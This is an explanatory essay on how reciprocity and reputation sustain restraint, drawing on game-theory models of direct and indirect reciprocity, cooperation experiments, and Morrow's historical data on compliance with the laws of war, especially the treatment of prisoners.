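Tit for tat responds to a beating the same way whether it is the enemy's first act or their first lapse in three years. People usually consider what they can infer from the beating about the other side. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) builds this kind of inference into a simulated player called the Bayesian Reciprocator. This player values its own payoff plus its partner's, with the partner's multiplied by the probability that the partner has the same values. It revises that probability after every act, taking into account what the partner believed at the time. If Alice refuses to help Bob just after Bob refused to help her, Bob therefore doesn't have to conclude that she is selfish.

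How B should interpret a beating can depend heavily on A's earlier conduct. As a simplified example, suppose each army does the opposite of what it intends in one month out of twenty, and B initially thinks A is equally likely to be a reciprocator, which intends restraint, or an army that always intends cruelty. If A starts with a beating, the probability that it is a reciprocator falls from 50 to 5 per cent. If the beating comes after three months of restraint, that probability stays above 99 per cent, and B can reasonably treat the beating as an accident.

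Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in evolutionary simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its rivals included unconditional cooperators and defectors, tit for tat and its generous version, win-stay-lose-shift, and extortionate strategies. The researchers varied the error rate, the length of the games and the ratio of benefit to cost. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, unconditional defectors took over unless errors were rare, games were long and the benefit-to-cost ratio was high. With it, cooperation survived more errors and smaller benefits, and it became the most common player in nearly all the conditions they tried.

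The selfish players in the model choose whatever benefits them most in the current encounter, so they don't pose as reciprocators in order to betray a partner later. The players also assume that they and their partners have seen the same events, but the armies that disagreed about half rations had not. The Bayesian Reciprocator gives no weight to a partner's welfare once it is sure that the partner is an unconditional altruist, because such a partner has different values from its own.

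### What people do in experiments

In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, pairs of people play for money, know the chance of another round, and start again with new partners when a game ends. For one set of payoffs, an estimated 30 per cent cooperate in the first round of their seventh game when the chance of another round is about 0.1, 49 per cent when it is 0.5, and 69 per cent when it is about 0.9.

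Dal Bó and Fréchette also collected estimates of the strategies behind these choices. Always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for most of the players in 15 of the 17 versions of the game. Few people cooperated unconditionally. Win-stay, lose-shift, which often does well in simulations, was never common. Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that people may find it hard to understand. A player who has defected by mistake has to defect again before cooperation resumes, and the partner is unlikely to see this as an attempt to make up. Rossetti and Hilbe conclude that the theory predicts fairly well when people cooperate, but is less good at predicting which strategies they use.

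Two of the 17 versions had payoffs very close to the armies'. In one, the continuation probability was 0.5, and an estimated 76 per cent of players always defected. In the other, it was 0.75, and only 11 per cent always defected. Both probabilities are above the basic threshold of 0.40, but cooperation was risk-dominant (the better choice if the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect) only at 0.75. The groups were small, with 50 and 38 people, but their results fit the pooled data. When cooperation is possible in equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperate about as much as they do in one-round games.

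Players in those experiments could see exactly what their partners had chosen. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber recruited 384 people at Harvard to play a game that, in most versions, reversed one choice in eight at random. Players saw what their partner had done but couldn't tell whether the partner had meant it. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, and one version used the armies' payoffs with 3 points added to each.

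People were slow to retaliate after these accidents. In the versions where cooperation was possible in equilibrium, they still cooperated 63 to 77 per cent of the time in the round after their partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. Once cooperation had broken down, they returned to it only 18 to 33 per cent of the time. The most common cooperative strategies were tit for two tats, a variant of it that punishes twice, and forms of grim trigger that wait for two or three defections. Many players said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error.

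An enemy could exploit this patience. If an army plays tit for two tats, its enemy can mistreat captives every other month without ever facing retaliation. Even so, the highest-earning strategies in these versions were lenient. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016.

Behaviour followed the theoretical threshold here too, though loosely. Players cooperated in 49 to 61 per cent of rounds when there was a cooperative equilibrium and in 32 per cent when there wasn't, even though always defecting earned the most in that version. In the other versions a substantial number of people always defected, although it paid them badly. Fudenberg and colleagues think these players were still learning, which is plausible, since the best strategy depends on what everyone else is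 doing and each person met only about eleven partners.

The effect of errors on the overall level of cooperation is less clear. Rossetti and Hilbe conclude from several studies that even a little noise reduces it. But in the version of the Harvard game most favourable to cooperation, people cooperated 78 per cent of the time without errors, 82 per cent when one choice in 16 went wrong, and 59 per cent when one in eight did. Occasional errors need not reduce cooperation much when people expect them.

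Most of the cooperation in these games seems to come from self-interest. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment in which Reuben and Suetens (2012) let players choose differently depending on whether a round was the last. Players cooperated less in the last round, and few cooperated then even when they knew their partner was cooperating. Dreber and colleagues (2014) had subjects play repeated games and also decide how much money to give a stranger who could do nothing in return. The more generous subjects cooperated more only in games where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, so kindness seems to matter mainly where reciprocity gives people no reason to cooperate.

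The percentages may not apply to prison camps. The Harvard subjects earned about $22 each by choosing between options labelled A and B, and defecting meant keeping a few points instead of paying them to benefit a stranger. Rossetti and Hilbe point out that people are sensitive to whether a payoff appears as a gain or a loss, even when the two games are identical in theory. An army whose captured soldiers were beaten may be much slower to forgive than these subjects were.

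People also carry their experience from one partner to the next. In the pooled data, those whose last partner had cooperated in the first round were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of their next game, although they were usually facing someone new. They could not find out how that person had treated anyone else.

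## How does reputation make restraint pay among strangers?

Now suppose people can find out how a new partner has treated others. Imagine a region where hundreds of small mercenary companies fight for different paymasters, and any two rarely meet twice. A captain who starves his prisoners has little to fear from their company, because he will probably never fight it again. But some other company will one day capture his men, and its captain may have heard what he did.

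If that captain treats the men accordingly, he is practising indirect reciprocity. Sigmund repeats a colleague's remark that direct reciprocity requires a face and indirect reciprocity requires a name.

### The donation game

Theorists usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. One player, the donor, can give up c to provide another player, the recipient, with a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither gets anything. Players keep meeting new partners at random, sometimes as donor and sometimes as recipient. A captain with prisoners helps by sparing them, giving up c to save their company b. The armies' game amounts to two donation games, one in each direction, with c = g = 2 and b = h = 5.

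Suppose donors help everyone except recipients they know to have a bad reputation, and a donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability q. Anyone who refuses to help a recipient with a good reputation gets a bad one, and anyone who helps such a recipient gets a good one, whatever they did before. A refusal therefore affects, on average, one later occasion when that player needs help.

A donor who helps pays c now and receives b on that later occasion. A donor who refuses pays nothing now, and receives b only if the next donor hasn't heard about it, which has probability 1 − q. Helping is better if

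b − c > (1 − q)b, or equivalently q > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 2, the threshold for q is 0.40. If the next captor has an even chance of knowing what a captain did, the captain gains 2 by mistreating prisoners and loses an expected 2.5. If the chance is only 0.3, the expected loss falls to 1.5 and mistreating them leaves him better off. This calculation ignores discounting. If the later occasion counts for only 0.72 as much as the present one, q must be above 2/(0.72 × 5), or about 0.56.

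The ratio c/b is the same as the armies' g/h. Restraint is worthwhile for two armies that see everything the other does only if the weight of the next round exceeds this ratio. When strangers care about the future as much as the present, the chance that the next partner knows how they behaved has to exceed it instead.

Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, compare this model with one in which everybody knows everybody's reputation but observers witness only some acts. In the second model, a person's reputation stays the same until someone witnesses another of their acts. Kim and Murase find that the chance that an act is witnessed doesn't affect whether cooperation is stable. If observers see one act in four, a captain who mistreats prisoners is only a quarter as likely to lose his good name, but a bad name lasts four times as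 long.

Reputation rewards restraint only when a captain expects to stay in business long enough to suffer from a bad name and can't tell which of his acts someone will witness. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, distinguish honest strategies from hypocritical ones, which cooperate in public and defect when nobody is likely to see. A captain who knows that no news leaves his camp can mistreat prisoners there and keep his good name by sparing others in public.

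### Why counting good deeds fails

The strategy requires donors to help people in good standing and refuse people in bad standing. Refusing causes a problem under scoring, the simplest rule for assigning reputations, which rates people as good if they helped last time and bad if they refused. A donor who follows the strategy by refusing someone in bad standing therefore ends up in bad standing too.

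Suppose a captain holds prisoners from a company with a bad name. If he mistreats them, he gains 2. But observers see only that he mistreated prisoners, so he gets a bad name too, and with q = 0.5 he expects to lose 2.5. He would do better to spare them. Under scoring, this calculation is the same whoever the prisoners are, so a captain does best either to spare all prisoners or to spare none, and never gains by discriminating between companies.

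People who help everyone do better than those who refuse to help wrongdoers. As Sigmund explains, this undermines cooperation, because once nobody refuses to help wrongdoers, those who never help go unpunished and spread.

The obvious remedy is to let people refuse a wrongdoer without losing their good name. Observers then have to consider the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did. Two rules that do this are simple standing and stern judging. The table shows the reputation that a donor gets under each rule:

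| What the donor does | Scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

Under simple standing, a captain keeps his good reputation however he treats prisoners from a bad company, so he saves 2 by mistreating them. Under stern judging, he would lose both the 2 and his good reputation by sparing them. Under either rule, he now has a reason to treat prisoners differently depending on their company's reputation.

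Both rules require more information than scoring does. To judge a captain, observers must know the reputation of the company whose men he mistreated. That reputation may depend on whose men the company mistreated before, and so on. Sigmund doubts that people normally know this much about one another, or could keep track of it if they did.

### The leading eight

In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa tested all 4,096 combinations of 16 strategies and 256 norms. A strategy determines whom to help, given one's own reputation and the recipient's. A norm determines how to judge a donor, given both reputations and what the donor did. Only eight combinations sustained high levels of cooperation and resisted every other strategy. Researchers call these the leading eight, and they include simple standing and stern judging.

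Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list four principles that all eight share. Good people help each other and stay good by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad. A good person may refuse to help a bad one and stay good. A bad person can become good again by helping a good one.

The eight differ only in rarer cases. Some approve of a good person who helps a bad one, while others, such as stern judging, don't. They also differ in how a bad person should treat another bad person and how observers should judge it. The first difference has two possibilities and the second has four, which gives eight combinations.

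Errors do little damage to these norms as long as everyone shares the same opinions. Kim and Murase give a formula for simple standing and stern judging with three kinds of error: observers assign the wrong reputation, a donor fails to give the help they intended, or observers mistake a refusal for help. If each happens 5 per cent of the time, b must be at least about 1.23 times c. For the captains, b is 2.5 times c.

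### Judging others by the standard one follows

Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested their norms only in the donation game. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) extended the search to snowdrift games, stag hunts, and every prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. In a snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to clear it, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, so each does best by doing whatever the other does.

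Peña and colleagues also let observers consider both players' actions and reputations, which gives 65,536 possible norms. Combining these with the 16 strategies gives 1,048,576 "moral systems", each consisting of a rule for acting and a rule for judging. For each system, they calculated how often people would cooperate and the share of possible payoffs for which the strategy would resist all 15 alternatives. In the main calculations, 2 per cent of attempts to cooperate fail and 2 per cent of judgments are wrong.

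A group of 1,024 systems was both highly cooperative and highly stable, with a clear gap in stability between them and the rest. In all of them, people in good standing cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. All of them also have what Peña and colleagues call a consistent norm. A norm is consistent with a strategy if, whenever the partner follows the strategy, observers approve of exactly those people who follow it too.

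Scoring fails this test because observers condemn the refusals that the strategy requires. Simple standing also fails, because observers approve of people who help wrongdoers when the strategy says to refuse them. Of the leading eight, only stern judging and consistent standing pass.

Consistency matters because reputations are useful only if they distinguish people who follow the strategy from people who don't. If observers approve of some departure from the strategy, people who make it can have reputations as good as everyone else's. They then receive just as much cooperation and may do better overall.

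### Making amends

The 1,024 systems use four strategies, which differ in what people do when their own standing is bad. Under the contrite strategy, they cooperate with everyone until their standing is good again. An army that accepts a month of retaliation under contrite tit for tat does something similar. Peña and colleagues prove that, if attempts to cooperate never fail and misjudgments are extremely rare, contrition and a consistent norm are together necessary and sufficient for a cooperative system to be stable in all the games they studied. This leaves 256 systems, of which consistent standing is the simplest.

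Contrition can make stern judging unstable in a snowdrift game. Suppose two drivers blocked by snow each get 8 if they shovel together. If only one shovels, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 10. If neither does, both get 0. When two people with bad reputations meet, perhaps after earlier misjudgments, stern judging requires each to refuse to shovel. Someone who follows this norm gets 0, regains a good reputation and then gets 8 with the next partner, for a total of 8. Someone who makes amends by shovelling alone gets 5. Observers disapprove, so the next partner also refuses to shovel, and the contrite person shovels alone again for another 5. The total is 10, so contrition spreads in this game.

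If the norm requires contrition instead, both people shovel and get 8, and each gets another 8 with their next partner, for a total of 16. Someone who refuses to make amends gets 10 at first, but keeps a bad reputation and gets only 5 from the next encounter, for a total of 15. Contrition yields more in every game studied, because two rounds of mutual cooperation give a higher total than exploiting someone once and being exploited once.

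The captains face a prisoner's dilemma, and all of the leading eight are stable in every game of that kind, so the captains don't need contrition for stability. But it seems likely that people apply the same morality to everything they do together, and if they do, contrition becomes important.

A consistent morality can still be harsh. Under another of the four strategies, people with bad reputations defect against everyone, and observers restore their good reputations for doing so. Peña and colleagues compare this to honour cultures, where a man who has lost face recovers it by retaliating.

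### What these results assume

In Peña and colleagues' model, one observer judges each encounter and everyone else adopts that judgment, so nobody disagrees about anyone's reputation. Mistakes are rare. All players face the same payoffs and meet at random. But a company so strong that nobody captures its men would have nothing to lose from a bad reputation, however well informed the others were.

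The newcomers used to test a system's stability behave differently from everyone else but judge others in the same way. The results therefore show which moral systems would last once a whole community had adopted them, but not how a community would come to adopt one.

Most of this work concerns encounters between two people. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied groups whose members contribute to a common fund. In groups of three, they found 128 combinations of norm and strategy that remained stable even when contributing was barely worthwhile. In all of them, people contribute if both of the others are in good standing, but someone in good standing withholds their contribution if one of the others is in bad standing, so the third member loses the benefit of that contribution too, even if they are in good standing.

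In 12 of the 128 combinations, groups can also settle into almost universal defection. Once too many people have bad reputations, too few good partners remain for the others to recover. This doesn't happen in the corresponding models of pairs.

### When people disagree

Captains hear different rumours and believe different people. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) shows that how stable cooperation is depends on how much people agree in their opinions of others. If their opinions are statistically independent, no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable.

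To see why, suppose a captain thinks badly of a company and holds some of its men. If he mistreats them, what observers think of him will depend on their opinion of that company, not on his. With independent opinions, his own view tells him nothing about theirs, so he gains nothing by acting on it. He does best either to spare everyone or to spare nobody. But the threat to mistreat only wrongdoers' men was what kept the other captains in line. (Murase and Hilbe leave open whether a population with several strategies could still sustain cooperation.)

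People agree more about reputations when many of them witness the same events, but how much more depends on the norm. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about a recipient always disagree about the donor too, unless one of them makes a mistake, so one disagreement leads to others. Murase and Hilbe calculate that even when everyone sees everything, if one person thinks well of someone, the chance that another person does too is only one half. According to *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024), no one can keep a good reputation with most of the population under these conditions.

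Simple standing does much better. With errors in 2 per cent of judgments, others share a good opinion of someone about 98 per cent of the time. But Murase and Hilbe's formulas imply that when one observer thinks badly of someone, there is about an even chance that another thinks well of them. A captain who mistreats the men of an apparently bad company therefore has about an even chance of looking like a wrongdoer himself. If observers' opinions always reach the next captor, he loses an expected 2.5, more than the 2 he gains, so he spares everyone and the norm fails. If b were 3.5, the expected loss would be only 1.75 and he would discriminate. In general, the norm fails in this setting when b, the benefit of cooperation, exceeds about twice c.

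Gossip can restore enough agreement. With the captains' payoffs and error rates of 2 per cent, stern judging is stable if, when one captain thinks well of a company, another agrees at least 71 per cent of the time. A public institution that issues judgments could do the same, but someone has to pay for it. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* points out that people may then free-ride on the institution.

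These findings make it hard to say how strict a community should be. Peña and colleagues find that when reputations are shared, observers should disapprove of those who cooperate with wrongdoers, at least if the norm is also to work in stag hunts. When opinions are private, more lenient norms tend to do better. Leniency can help even when reputations are shared. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2024) examines a model in which people regain their good names once others have punished them. In that model, condemning good people for helping bad ones can make cooperation collapse, while more generous norms can preserve it.

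### Why bystanders would punish

In the donation game, a bystander who refuses to help a wrongdoer saves c. Under both simple standing and stern judging, the bystander also keeps a good reputation, and so needs no further reason to punish. This can be dangerous, because a captain who profits from mistreating the men of bad companies has an incentive to believe the worst about the companies he fights.

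Other punishments cost the bystander something. Kim and Murase add an option to pay α to make the recipient lose β. Under the norms they examine, people who fail to punish a wrongdoer get a bad name and risk punishment themselves. For bystanders to punish and everyone else to cooperate, it is enough that

q(b + β) > c and q(b + β) > α.

Suppose a captain can give up 1 to inflict a loss of 8 on a company with a bad name, and the chance of knowing a reputation is only 0.2. If bystanders only withheld help, the expected loss from a bad name would be 0.2 × 5 = 1, too little to deter a cruelty that gains 2. With punishment, the expected loss is 0.2 × (5 + 8) = 2.6, which is enough both to deter the cruelty and to make bystanders give up 1 to punish it.

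Punishment works here because it is rare. People cooperate with anyone whose reputation they don't know and punish only those they know to be bad, a rule Kim and Murase compare to the presumption of innocence. If errors often give innocent people bad reputations, or if attempts to help often fail, bystanders punish so much that everyone can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

Disagreement makes punishment riskier for the punisher. Murase and Hilbe point to earlier work suggesting that group members can sanction an offence only if it is close to common knowledge. If others don't believe an offence occurred, a lone punisher may look like the aggressor. A captain who is sure that a company killed its prisoners may do nothing until he is sure that the other captains know.

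Reputation also depends on people who know about a cheat taking the trouble to tell others, and Otto, in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*, asks why they should. Otto's model implies that communities rely more on reputation when people are less patient, restrict their moral obligations to their own group and have many reciprocal relationships. They rely more on revenge when people are patient and believe that a victim who fails to respond loses honour. Data on 128 preindustrial societies and on 272 present-day regions in 46 countries fit these predictions. But the data are observational and cultural traits tend to occur together, so it is difficult to tell which traits matter.

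Sigmund reports that many participants in experiments pay to punish someone who broke a norm, even when they only observed the violation. This shows that bystanders may be willing to punish, but not that they benefit from it, since some may punish simply because they are angry.

### Does being watched change behaviour?

Sigmund reports that in economic experiments, people known to have helped others are usually more likely to receive help from third parties. People are also often more than twice as likely to help if they know others will hear about their decision.

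The average effect of observation is much smaller. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 134 results from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. The correlation between being observed and behaving generously was 0.141, so observation accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The correlation was 0.170 in the laboratory and 0.077 elsewhere.

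These figures don't necessarily contradict Sigmund's. Bradley and colleagues included many studies in which a good reputation could bring no reward, and some in which participants merely had the impression that someone was watching. They also had to leave out several experiments on indirect reciprocity because all the participants could see one another's decisions, so there was no unobserved group to compare them with. The theory predicts larger effects when reputation has consequences, and this is what they found:

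| Type of study | Correlation between observation and generosity |
|---|---|
| Decisions couldn't affect how others responded later | 0.119 |
| Decisions could affect how others responded later | 0.248 |
| Single decision | 0.106 |
| Repeated decisions | 0.269 |

The correlation was higher when the observers were people who took no part (0.352) than when they were other participants (0.154). This doesn't fit the theory, which suggests that people should care most about other participants, who can reward or punish them. Only 12 studies used observers who took no part, and in one of them the observers stood directly behind the participants. People may respond to scrutiny itself, whether or not they have anything to gain from it.

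A person's reputation may also matter less than how they treat their partner. *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* reports an experiment with about 700 people, who cooperated less with partners who had a bad reputation than with those who had a good or unknown one. They treated partners with good and unknown reputations about the same, which fits the rule of giving strangers the benefit of the doubt. Reputation had some effect across the 20 rounds each pair played, but the partner's actual strategy had an effect about eleven times as large (0.183 against 0.016 on the study's measure of effect size).

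Few of these experiments involve people who depend on one another for a living. *Indirect Reciprocity, Resource Sharing, and Environmental Risk* (Howe, Murphy and colleagues, 2016) reports one from subsistence villages on the Kamchatka Peninsula in north-east Siberia. Participants contributed to a common fund, faced random individual losses and could then share what they had. When they could build reputations, their behaviour was consistent with indirect reciprocity and with a local norm of helping those in need.

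Nearly all of this research measures generosity, such as giving money, blood or time. People may care more about a reputation for cruelty than about one for stinginess, but these experiments don't test that. The experiments suggest that the effect of reputation on a prison camp would depend heavily on whether outsiders could visit and whether the captors expected to need those outsiders later.

### Victims who cannot retaliate

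When only two armies were involved, an army that could not harm its enemy could obtain no restraint from it. Reputation can give a captor a reason for restraint even when his captives have no power to retaliate. Suppose a captain captures the last survivors of a company. Nobody is left to avenge them, and he would still gain 2 by mistreating them. But if other captains consider the survivors to be in good standing, and the next captain to capture his own men has an even chance of having heard what he did, he can expect to lose 2.5 through his cruelty, which is more than he gains.

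The bystanders also don't have to mistreat anyone to deter the captain. A town could close its gates to him, or a paymaster could hire someone else. Either loss deters him if its size, multiplied by the chance that it happens, is greater than 2. The harm that deters cruelty can therefore come entirely from people who were never its victims, provided they find out about it, agree that it was wrong and are willing to act. In these models, though, everyone who needs help can also give it, so the models don't show whether bystanders would do the same for a victim who could never help anyone.

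## Has reciprocity restrained cruelty in war?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models and from experiments in which people played for small sums. War is a harder test of reciprocity because cruelty often brings an immediate advantage, armies can hide it, and no court can reliably stop it while the fighting lasts. The two sides are also killing each other within the rules already, so a threat to break those rules may not frighten anyone much.

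### What a treaty adds

An army willing to show restraint still has to know what the enemy will count as a violation. The political scientist James Morrow (2014) argues in *Order within Anarchy* that the laws of war help produce restraint by giving both sides the same expectations. Treaties specify in advance how much food prisoners must get, what work they may do and who counts as a prisoner. A government that ratifies one announces that it means to follow those rules, at least if its enemy does. Governments that intend to ignore the rules often don't ratify, which gives their enemies some warning.

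Treaties also separate one kind of conduct from another, so an army whose wounded have been shot has less reason to respond with poison gas. Morrow looked for retaliation across issues and found little sign of it.

But the parties still have to enforce the rules themselves. The legal scholar Eric Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, explains that governments comply mainly when the enemy's retaliation would outweigh any temporary gain from a violation. This is the condition g ≤ δh. A government that does better when nobody follows the rules has no such reason to comply, and its enemies know this.

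Soldiers face a similar problem. Suppose that a soldier always loses 1 by breaking the rules, because he hates doing it or because the enemy does the same to him. If he keeps the rules, he loses nothing when the enemy keeps them too, but loses 5 when the enemy doesn't, perhaps because a man with a white flag has a grenade. He does better to break the rules if he thinks the chance that the enemy will break them is above 1/5. An army of such men might never harm a prisoner, or might shoot everyone who tries to surrender, depending on what they have heard about the enemy.

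### Wars from 1900 to 1991

Draft chapters of Morrow's book, in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), give figures on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War. Each case covers how one side treated one enemy on one of nine issues, for example how France treated German prisoners in the First World War. Morrow and his assistants sorted the cases into four levels of compliance, based on how serious and how frequent the violations were. Of the 947 cases with enough evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent none. High compliance can still include occasional major violations.

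Enemies tended to behave alike. They had the same level of compliance in 54 per cent of comparisons, and were at most one level apart in 93 per cent. But even if the two sides' conduct had been unrelated, about 78 per cent would have been within one level of each other, and 33 per cent would have matched exactly. Enemies may also behave alike for reasons other than retaliation. For example, two armies may both leave museums alone because neither gains anything by shelling them.

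The timing of violations is better evidence. IILJ's draft estimates that once one side had broken a rule, the other had roughly a five-in-six chance of breaking it within five days. By comparison, a side had about a 15 per cent chance of breaking a given rule unprovoked in the first month of a war. Some of the quick second violations may not have been retaliation, since both armies often take their first prisoners in the same battle.

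Violations rarely began near the end of a war, although the theory suggests that restraint should be weakest then. The estimated daily risk of a first violation fell to about an eighth of its initial level within a year. Morrow found only nine cases in which serious violations began after more than a year of fighting. The violator was clearly losing in one of them and clearly winning in none. The early timing fits another prediction of his model, that a government which expects to gain from breaking a rule has no reason to wait.

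These figures cover only first violations, so they can't show whether armies that were already cruel became worse. On 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce Japan's surrender, a group of Japanese officers at Fukuoka took seventeen captured American airmen out of the city and beheaded them. Japan had been mistreating prisoners for years, and the war in which its enemies could have retaliated was over. But in 1948 a military commission convicted 25 officers of these and other killings.

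Compliance varied more by issue than by any other factor Morrow measured. The table gives the sum of the two enemies' scores, from 2 (both complied fully) to 8 (neither complied at all).

| Issue | Pairs of enemies | Both sides broke the rules | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 9% | 2.5 |
| Ceasefires | 34 | 44% | 3.3 |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 34% | 3.4 |
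| Conduct at sea | 50 | 32% | 3.6 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 88% | 4.2 |
| Wounded soldiers | 59 | 68% | 4.2 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 73% | 4.6 |
| Civilians | 90 | 88% | 5.1 |

Morrow's explanation is that some rules are much easier for individuals to break. A soldier can't use poison gas unless his commanders supply it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner or a farmer. The enemy then has to guess whether the killing was policy. Civilians also have few ways to retaliate.

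Among issues of similar difficulty, compliance was better when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty than when neither had. On the four issues at the bottom of the table, where compliance is hardest, the average combined score (lower is better) was 4.40 with joint ratification and 5.09 with none. On the other four, it was 2.84 and 3.21. The averages across all eight issues were nearly equal, at 3.78 and 3.74, because most of the pairs that had both ratified were dealing with the harder issues. Joint ratification also made each side respond more strongly to the other's violations, by about 25 per cent to more than 150 per cent, depending on the comparison. Pairs in which only one side had ratified had the worst overall average, 4.23.

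Compliance also depends on the type of government. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, reports that democracies that ratify a treaty are more likely to comply with it, while ratification has no such effect on other governments. In the draft chapters, democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all, partly because democracies carried out most of the century's big bombing campaigns and no treaty on aerial bombing ever came into force. Morrow takes this as evidence that legal commitments restrain democracies more than general moral scruples do. That may be right, but governments choose which treaties to ratify, and some may ratify because they already intend to comply.

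### Prisoners on different fronts

Morrow (2001), in *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties*, gives several reasons why prisoners are a special problem. Their own army can't see how the enemy treats them. Early in the Pacific war, Japan refused to let the Red Cross visit its American and Commonwealth prisoners, and their governments took months or years to learn what was happening. Prisoners are also in the most danger before they reach a camp, while they are trying to surrender to frightened or angry men.

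Governments also differ in how they want the enemy to treat their captured soldiers. Some find bad treatment useful, because their other soldiers will then fight on when they might have surrendered.

The prisoner-of-war treaties address some of these problems. The Red Cross and neutral governments, known as protecting powers, inspect camps, list prisoners and carry their mail. Each army is also responsible for punishing its own soldiers' offences, so that the enemy doesn't have to do it by taking revenge on someone else.

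Where these arrangements work, reciprocity can be very exact. After the raid on Dieppe in 1942, Germany found that Canadian troops had tied the hands of some German prisoners. German guards then tied the hands of Commonwealth prisoners, and Britain did the same to German prisoners, but neither side went on to starve its prisoners.

Elsewhere in the same war, prisoners died in enormous numbers. Morrow collected these estimates of how many died in captivity:

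| Prisoners | Held by | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| German | United States and Commonwealth | under 1% |
| American and Commonwealth | Germany | 4% |
| Japanese | Soviet Union | 10% |
| German | Soviet Union | 15–33% |
| American and Commonwealth | Japan | 27% |
| Soviet | Germany | around 60% |

On the western front of the Second World War, both sides had ratified the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners and held many of the other's soldiers, and most prisoners survived. The Soviet Union had not signed the convention, and Japan had not ratified it. This pattern fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. Chilton points out in *Gaming the Laws of War* that Germany had ratified the relevant treaties and still treated its prisoners very differently on the western and eastern fronts. Nazi racial policy also differed between the fronts, so the comparison can't show how much of the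 difference was due to reciprocity.

The order of events suggests that much of Germany's cruelty toward Soviet prisoners wasn't retaliation. Germany ordered its troops to execute captured Soviet political officers as part of the invasion, and IILJ's draft dates the first German violation against Soviet prisoners to the first day. Germany had no earlier Soviet cruelty in that campaign to avenge. The Germans eventually improved the food and working hours of Soviet prisoners in the mines, but only because starving men produced so little coal.

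Reciprocity doesn't fully explain American conduct in the Pacific either. On the battlefield, it broke down between soldiers who feared each other. American soldiers often killed Japanese who tried to surrender, partly because others had pretended to surrender and then attacked. But the United States generally followed the convention in its treatment of the few Japanese who reached its camps, even though Japan had never ratified it and was starving American prisoners.

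### Enemies with nothing to fear

Japanese soldiers learned that if they surrendered, their country would regard them as dead. In August 1941 Stalin declared that Soviet soldiers who surrendered were traitors and liable to execution. In the armies' game, both governments lowered h, which weakened any threat to retaliate against their captured soldiers.

The threat is empty if a side holds no captives. In the summer of 1941 Germany captured hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers, while the Soviet Union held few German prisoners whose treatment it could bargain over. The same problem arises with weapons. According to IILJ's draft, Ethiopia had too few aircraft to answer Italian bombing in 1935, and China had no chemical weapons to answer Japan's use of them from 1937. These are real examples of the unequal armies described earlier.

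If one side hopes to exterminate the other, every term in g ≤ δh works against restraint. Killing is itself the aim, so g is large. The killers expect to leave nobody who could retaliate, so they expect no later rounds and little harm in return. Their victims have no reason to hold back, because they expect to die whatever they do.

Reciprocity can also fail when the victims belong to the killers' own state. During the First World War, the Ottoman government had its Armenian subjects massacred. Russia, its enemy, tried to protect Armenians and recruited some of them as soldiers, but did not respond with similar atrocities against Turkish civilians. This is one of the clearest failures of reciprocity in Morrow's data. It is hard to wish that Russia had retaliated in this way, and doing so might not have saved anyone.

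### Truces in the trenches

In the best-known example of reciprocity in war, soldiers in opposing trenches on parts of the Western Front in the First World War disobeyed orders and largely left one another alone. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* describes how they timed their shelling so that the men opposite could predict it and take cover. Axelrod, in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, relies on a history by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who used diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions.

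Trench warfare met most of the conditions for restraint. The same units faced each other for weeks, could see when the other side stopped holding back, and could hurt it badly in return. Axelrod therefore interpreted the truces as tit for tat.

Generals ended many of the truces by ordering raids, which let them monitor their own men better. Soldiers could satisfy an order to fire by aiming at nothing, but a raid was harder to fake because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties. The deaths on both sides then made the survivors want revenge.

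Critics doubt that tit for tat is the right explanation. A piece on Good Authority, a political science website, argues that Axelrod misapplied game theory to the trenches, as the political scientist Joanne Gowa also argued in 1986. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side must gain by attacking whether or not the other does. The generals gained from the shooting, but a private who fired at a quiet trench gained very little and might draw attention to his position. If he was safer not firing in any case, he would have held his fire even without the threat of retaliation.

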